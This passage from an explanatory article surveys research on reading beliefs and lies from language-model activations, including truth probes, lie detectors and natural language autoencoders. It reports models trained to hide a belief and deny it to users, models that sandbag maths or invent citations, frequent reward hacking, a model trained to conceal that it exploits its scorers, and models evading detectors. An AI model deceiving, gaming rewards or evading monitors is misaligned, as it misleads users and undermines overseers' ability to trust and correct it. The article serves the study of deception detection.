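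The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change. Larger models may adapt more to a conversation, or the smallest may be worse at following one. Contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels, was less reliable still. After a long conversation, its probes often scored below chance even on general facts.

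### Changing the answer without changing the probe's direction

The effect of steering can also depend on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found another direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicts whether "Yes" would be correct. Steering along it made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras when there was no conversation in the context, but more likely to answer "No" after the chakras conversation. For questions about consciousness, the effect was similar before and after the conversation. Because this direction comes from a different token, the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads after the answer.

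In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, the models affirmed 41% to 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' scores for these claims also moved towards "true".

If the persona changed the answers through the truth directions, removing those directions should have undone most of the change, but it reduced the effect by only 0% to 13%. For example, if a model affirms 5% of the falsehoods normally and 65% as the scholar, the effect is 60 points. A 13% reduction would remove about 8 points, so the model would still affirm about 57% of the falsehoods.

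A probe at the answer position accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect, although it had looked more promising because its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94. Ghosh found similar results when the models wrote full sentences and when lightweight fine-tuning replaced the prompt.

The persona thus seems to change the probe's score and the model's answer through largely separate mechanisms. The truth direction therefore largely fails Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion here. Marks and Tegmark could reverse a model's answers by adding a truth direction, but the persona seems able to change answers without acting through that direction.

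The result is recent and comes from a forum post. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism. The study covers only linear probes, and the removed information may survive elsewhere in the activations. The percentages describe only the change that the persona causes. A model could rely on a truth direction when it answers as itself and on something else when it plays a scholar.

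### Did the belief change?

When a probe's output reverses during a conversation, the model's belief may have changed and the probe may have read it correctly. Alternatively, the probe's direction may have tracked something like "what the current speaker would treat as true" all along, rather than belief. This matches the model's own view only when the model speaks as itself.

A model ought to update when the context contains good evidence that a fact has changed, so a probe's score can reasonably change after new text. But a scripted conversation in which the model praises chakras contains no evidence about them, and copying one side of an argument and then the other gives the model no reason to change its belief each time. Lampinen and colleagues also think role-play explains their results better than a change of belief.

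Personas don't always change a truth probe's scores much. Sturgeon and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to take on the personas of historical figures. The model identified itself as the intended person every time, but the prompts had little effect on the probe. Scores fell less for falsehoods the person would have accepted than for those the person would have rejected, so the studies disagree mainly about the size of the shift. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues read the model's reply. This probably doesn't explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the reply. A long conversation in which the model seems to have defended a claim may affect it more than a description of a character does.

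Behaviour can help distinguish the two interpretations. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether versions of Llama 3.3 70B with three kinds of additional training defended a claim when challenged and relied on it in later reasoning. Persona fine-tuning used 300 questions answered in character. Character training used a written account of a figure's outlook, followed by self-descriptions in the figure's voice. The third kind used bad medical advice, which also makes models behave harmfully on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment). In the table, probe shifts are on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

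| Training | Probe shift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows cover falsehoods that the figure would have believed. In the last row, the probe shift is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while the other numbers cover a wider range of falsehoods.

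Sturgeon and colleagues took a model fine-tuned to play Darwin and had it assert that the luminiferous aether carries light. When the user asked whether it was sure, the model stayed in character but gave up the claim, saying that it was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. Across personas, the models defended about 7% of claims with a probe score one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The probe score is therefore weakly related to how committed a model is to a claim.

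These tests would be more decisive if they continued after the role ended. A model that consistently plays a believer in chakras will defend them and reason from them for as long as the conversation calls for it. If the user then asks for help marking a biology exam and the model still accepts chakras as anatomy, a change of belief becomes more plausible. If it marks them wrong but praises them again when the earlier conversation resumes, it was probably playing a role. Asking the model what it really thinks is less informative because, as *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out, everything in the prompt can influence the response, including that request.

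Another test is to look for a direction that keeps ranking the factual answers higher throughout the chakras conversation. If there is one, the model still contains the factual view, and the probe that reversed was tracking something else. The opposite-day training was a small step towards finding such a direction, but it covered only one instruction. Researchers could train a probe on many roles and conversations, with every answer labelled by the facts, and test it on roles it has not seen. Failing to find the direction would not prove that the factual view had gone, because the search might have missed it.

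A model can have a separate direction for what a character would accept as true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate falsehoods that a historical figure would have believed from those the figure would have rejected. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. This is weak evidence that the separation serves a function in the model, but it counts against the simplest version of the second interpretation, in which a truth probe just measures what the character would say.

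When a persona comes from a prompt or a conversation, the evidence favours a change of role over a change of belief. Probe scores can swing back within a turn, and in Ghosh's experiments the answers hardly depended on the directions that moved. A change of belief is more plausible after training on bad medical advice, where the probe scores, the model's defence of its claims and its later reasoning all shifted together. That training also rotated the truth direction, to a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original, so Sturgeon and colleagues had to train a new probe for the altered model. The new probe is unlikely to have created the effect, because the original probe showed shifts at least as large.

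## Reading beliefs in models that say something else

A probe that reads beliefs is hardest to test on a model that says one thing and believes another. The model's answer doesn't show what it believes, so we need another way to find that out before we can tell whether the probe is right.

### Knowing the belief in advance

Researchers often define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes is false. To get examples of lies, they build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait. Suppose we fine-tune a model until it says that the sky is green. That output could have at least three explanations.

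| What the training did | The model's view | Is it lying? |
|---|---|---|
| Taught it to hide its view | The sky is blue | Yes |
| Changed its view | The sky is green | No |
| Taught it to produce "green" as a reflex | Plays no part in the answer | Not in the usual sense |

If a model says the sky is green, a probe that scores "The sky is green" as true is wrong if the model secretly believes the sky is blue, and right if the model believes what it says. Unless we know which it believes, we can't tell whether the probe or the label is wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that this makes testing lie detectors partly circular, because showing that the model secretly believes the sky is blue is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test a detector only on lies that some other method has exposed, and these may be easier to detect than the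 rest.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses animals to explain why a model trained to assert a falsehood may not be lying. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. One test is to change what the target believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs.

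Lies are no easier to label when researchers prompt them. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. This didn't happen when they used the wording "Pretend you are Qwen". The first prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying.

In another example, the user asked Gemma 3 27B for a one-letter answer to a biology question and said the correct letter would help build a bioweapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained it had done so on purpose. A rule that compares answers with and without the threat would label this a lie, even though Gemma had told the user what it was doing.

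How a model acts on a belief also depends on its aims, which we often don't know. In a conversation, its only actions are more statements. Smith and colleagues think agents that use tools may give better evidence, because their actions can contradict their statements.

### Thirteen models with a secret

In a June 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For example, one model trained to conceal a belief that the user was female still assumed 23% of the time that the user was male. Many of these organisms were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even without the extra training. When asked about four hidden traits it did not have, the original Llama model said it had them in 17.5% to 20%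 of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

The team trained 13 organisms of its own from those two Qwen models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some acted on a hidden belief about the user's gender. Others deliberately made mistakes on maths questions in English, invented academic citations or promoted themselves. When a user asked one of the gender models to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form "allée". When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew but should deny this, and then replied that it had no information.

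The researchers checked in two ways whether the models held the hidden beliefs. First, they discarded every response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But training had included examples of such reasoning, so the models might only have been imitating it. The researchers then tested two types of organism on new tasks where the belief mattered indirectly. Among the gender models, the older Qwen model acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions, some of which hid the maths in a word puzzle.

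For comparison, the team prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. They used only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then tested four detectors on both kinds of lie:

- The reasoning judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the written reasoning as well as the answer.
- The Apollo probe, from work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), learns a direction from activations under honest and deceptive instructions. Its score for a reply is the average over the reply's tokens.
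- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it has just lied and reads the activation at its "yes" or "no".
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions about other things and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers. It does not read activations.

The table gives medians for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so random guessing gives 0.5.

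| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes still ranked lies above honest answers more often than chance, so some of the loss comes from the threshold. The researchers had set it so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary replies. If the Apollo probe also flagged 1% of the honest answers here, its balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that it flagged only 5% of the lies.

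To test whether training had caused the poor results, Cooney and colleagues gave an unmodified Qwen model the gender secret as an instruction. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions again performed near chance, so they seem to fail on this kind of secret whether the model is trained on it or told it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the trained organisms, but the test favoured it because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge read that same reasoning. The results on prompted lies also show how much the judge relies on written reasoning. It scored 0.95 and 0.97 on the two unmodified Qwen models but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering.

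All four detectors did better on prompted lies from more capable models, which gives some hope for the method. But Cooney and colleagues want to know whether detectors could support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping". Suppose we start with a 10% suspicion that a model is lying, and use a detector that catches 31% of lies and clears 99% of honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of 0.65. If it raises no alarm, the probability of a lie becomes

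(0.10 × 0.69) / (0.10 × 0.69 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.07

so a clean result barely reduces the suspicion. Cooney and colleagues conclude that such claims are far out of reach, although a weak detector could still help alongside other evidence.

### Thresholds and labels in other studies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while falsely flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens even though the method scores whole replies. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from whole-reply scores, the detection rate on the role-playing scenarios fell to 73.2%.

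Other probes are just as sensitive to the threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they allowed 1%.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of prompted and trained lies by Kretschmar and colleagues, had already found that both Apollo-style probes and unrelated questions performed close to chance in many settings. It establishes a model's belief by asking several times without any pressure to lie, then labels a later contradiction as a lie. This assumes that the belief stays the same under pressure. The Gemma example comes from one of its settings, before Kretschmar and colleagues revised it. When Cooney and colleagues had a language model review that setting's labels for Llama 3.3 70B, it disagreed with 34% of the lie labels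 and 13% of the honest labels. Wrong labels may therefore explain some of the poor results.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, had similar trouble with about 200,000 examples, and a review changed about a quarter of the labels. The team fine-tuned language models to answer whether they had lied, rather than training probes. These detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the types of lie they were trained on, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Training on one kind of false claim of inability helped with another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suspect the detectors learned what each setting looks like.

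Methods that read text also did better in a July 2026 contest. According to the *aletheia retrospective* by EleutherAI, a research group that took part, the Did-You-Lie probe supplied as a baseline had an average balanced accuracy of 0.502. EleutherAI tested five linear probes of its own, and each ranked lies below honest answers on at least one dataset. Its best text-only method, which had a small model answer the question itself and then check the suspect model's claims, reached an AUROC of 0.926. Adding information from inside the suspect model raised this only to 0.945. But because the text-only method relies on the small model's answers, it would flag an honest mistake and miss a lie about something the small model can't answer correctly.

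### Implanted facts

Researchers can also try to avoid the circularity by training a belief into a model and then treating it as known. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues tested how well this works. For each false fact, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, they had a language model write tens of thousands of documents from a world where the fact was true, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them. For comparison, they tried persuasive prompts that stated the same facts.

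A truth probe trained on general knowledge usually classified the new claim as true and the one it replaced as false, whether the model had been prompted with the new claim or had learned it from documents. The exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. When another model argued against the claims, the models often gave up the prompted ones but mostly defended those learned from documents. The standard probe therefore can't distinguish claims a model will defend from claims it is only going along with.

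In a stricter test, researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and left 20 other topics alone. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate false statements from true ones, whether or not they were implanted, and tested it on the remaining topic. If one direction marked all the implanted falsehoods as false, the probe should have found it. The probe identified most of them, but it classified as true every false fact about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

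The model may still have believed the facts that the probe did identify. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems, and the training documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. So the probe may have detected where a claim came from rather than whether the model accepted it.

Behaviour doesn't always show what a model believes either. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. The model may have no single belief about the law for a probe to read. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers have to verify an implanted belief in the same ways as any other.

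### Detecting cheating

A detector of behaviour avoids much of this difficulty, because researchers can check its labels against what the model did. One such behaviour is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max did this in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. The company used simple, artificial coding examples to find a difference-of-means direction for reward hacking. Probes based on this direction generalised well beyond those examples and caught cases that a language model reading the written reasoning had missed.

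Goodfire takes this as evidence that models "know" when they are cheating, and also cites the internet texts that activate the direction most. One is about computers built to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. Another describes an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. These examples show that the direction responds to more than the wording of code. But both texts describe cheating by others, and a direction for the general idea of cheating would respond to them too, whether or not the model regarded its own work as cheating.

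The probe in *AgentDecept* reached an AUROC of 0.979 without reading the deceiver's beliefs. The agents that falsified their claims were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed transcripts of what the agents had done. The score therefore measures how well one model's activations reveal another's deception.

To test the stronger claim, researchers could measure the signal when a model takes a forbidden shortcut, when it takes the same shortcut with permission, and when it only reads about the shortcut. A signal that was strong only in the first case would be better evidence that the model sees itself as cheating. For monitoring, the weaker reading may be enough. But training a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable, because the model may learn to evade it instead of becoming honest, as *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors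 can Induce Honesty or Evasion* describes.

### Describing activations in words

A probe answers only the question its labels pose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a reader that needs no question. It consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation, ĥ. Training reduces the average of

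‖h − ĥ‖²

so a description earns a better score if it lets the reconstructor get closer to the original. The trained pairs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, where always guessing the average activation would explain none.

The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could in principle read information that isn't stored along a direction. It could also infer things the activation doesn't contain. That risk is the usual reason for using only linear maps to read activations.

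Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some descriptions by editing them. In one test, a system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit didn't mention which number to choose, so the description had apparently captured something the model used to decide. But the original behaviour was fragile, and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

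Another set of checks concerned whether Opus 4.6 thinks it is being tested. Nobody can observe this belief directly, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect it. For each transcript, they read descriptions at 50 random tokens and flagged the transcript if any description indicated a test.

| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests instead of real use | More flags | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, compared with 4% for real coding sessions |
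| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | More or fewer flags | As expected on all six tests |
| More realistic prompts | Fewer flags | Equal or fewer on all 11 tests, though some differences were within the noise |

In seven of the ten tests above 5%, the model never said it suspected a test. The method partly avoids the circularity, because the researchers needed to know only which way the belief should move. It doesn't show how strongly the model holds the belief, and the descriptions can reflect a conversation's topic rather than a belief. For example, both coding sessions that the method flagged were conversations about designing tests.

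The method also helped with a model that conceals its aims. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this. The training included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 such flaws. An AI agent that could talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations sometimes discovered this motive without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, started as a copy of the concealing model, so some of what it wrote could have come from its own memory of the training documents rather than from the activations.

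The descriptions also contain many false details. One description for a passage about Korean history named a historical source that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several tokens. They could measure this only for claims about the text, because they had nothing to check claims about the model's thinking against.

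The errors arise partly because the training objective does not penalise false additions, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out. If "a passage about Korean history" and "a passage about Korean history that quotes a king" lead to the same reconstructed activation, both descriptions get the same score, even if the passage quotes nobody.

More training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. But Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen reduced these details by training on the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single one. Bazzani and Mossing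 (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or expose something the model made up without saying so. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training.
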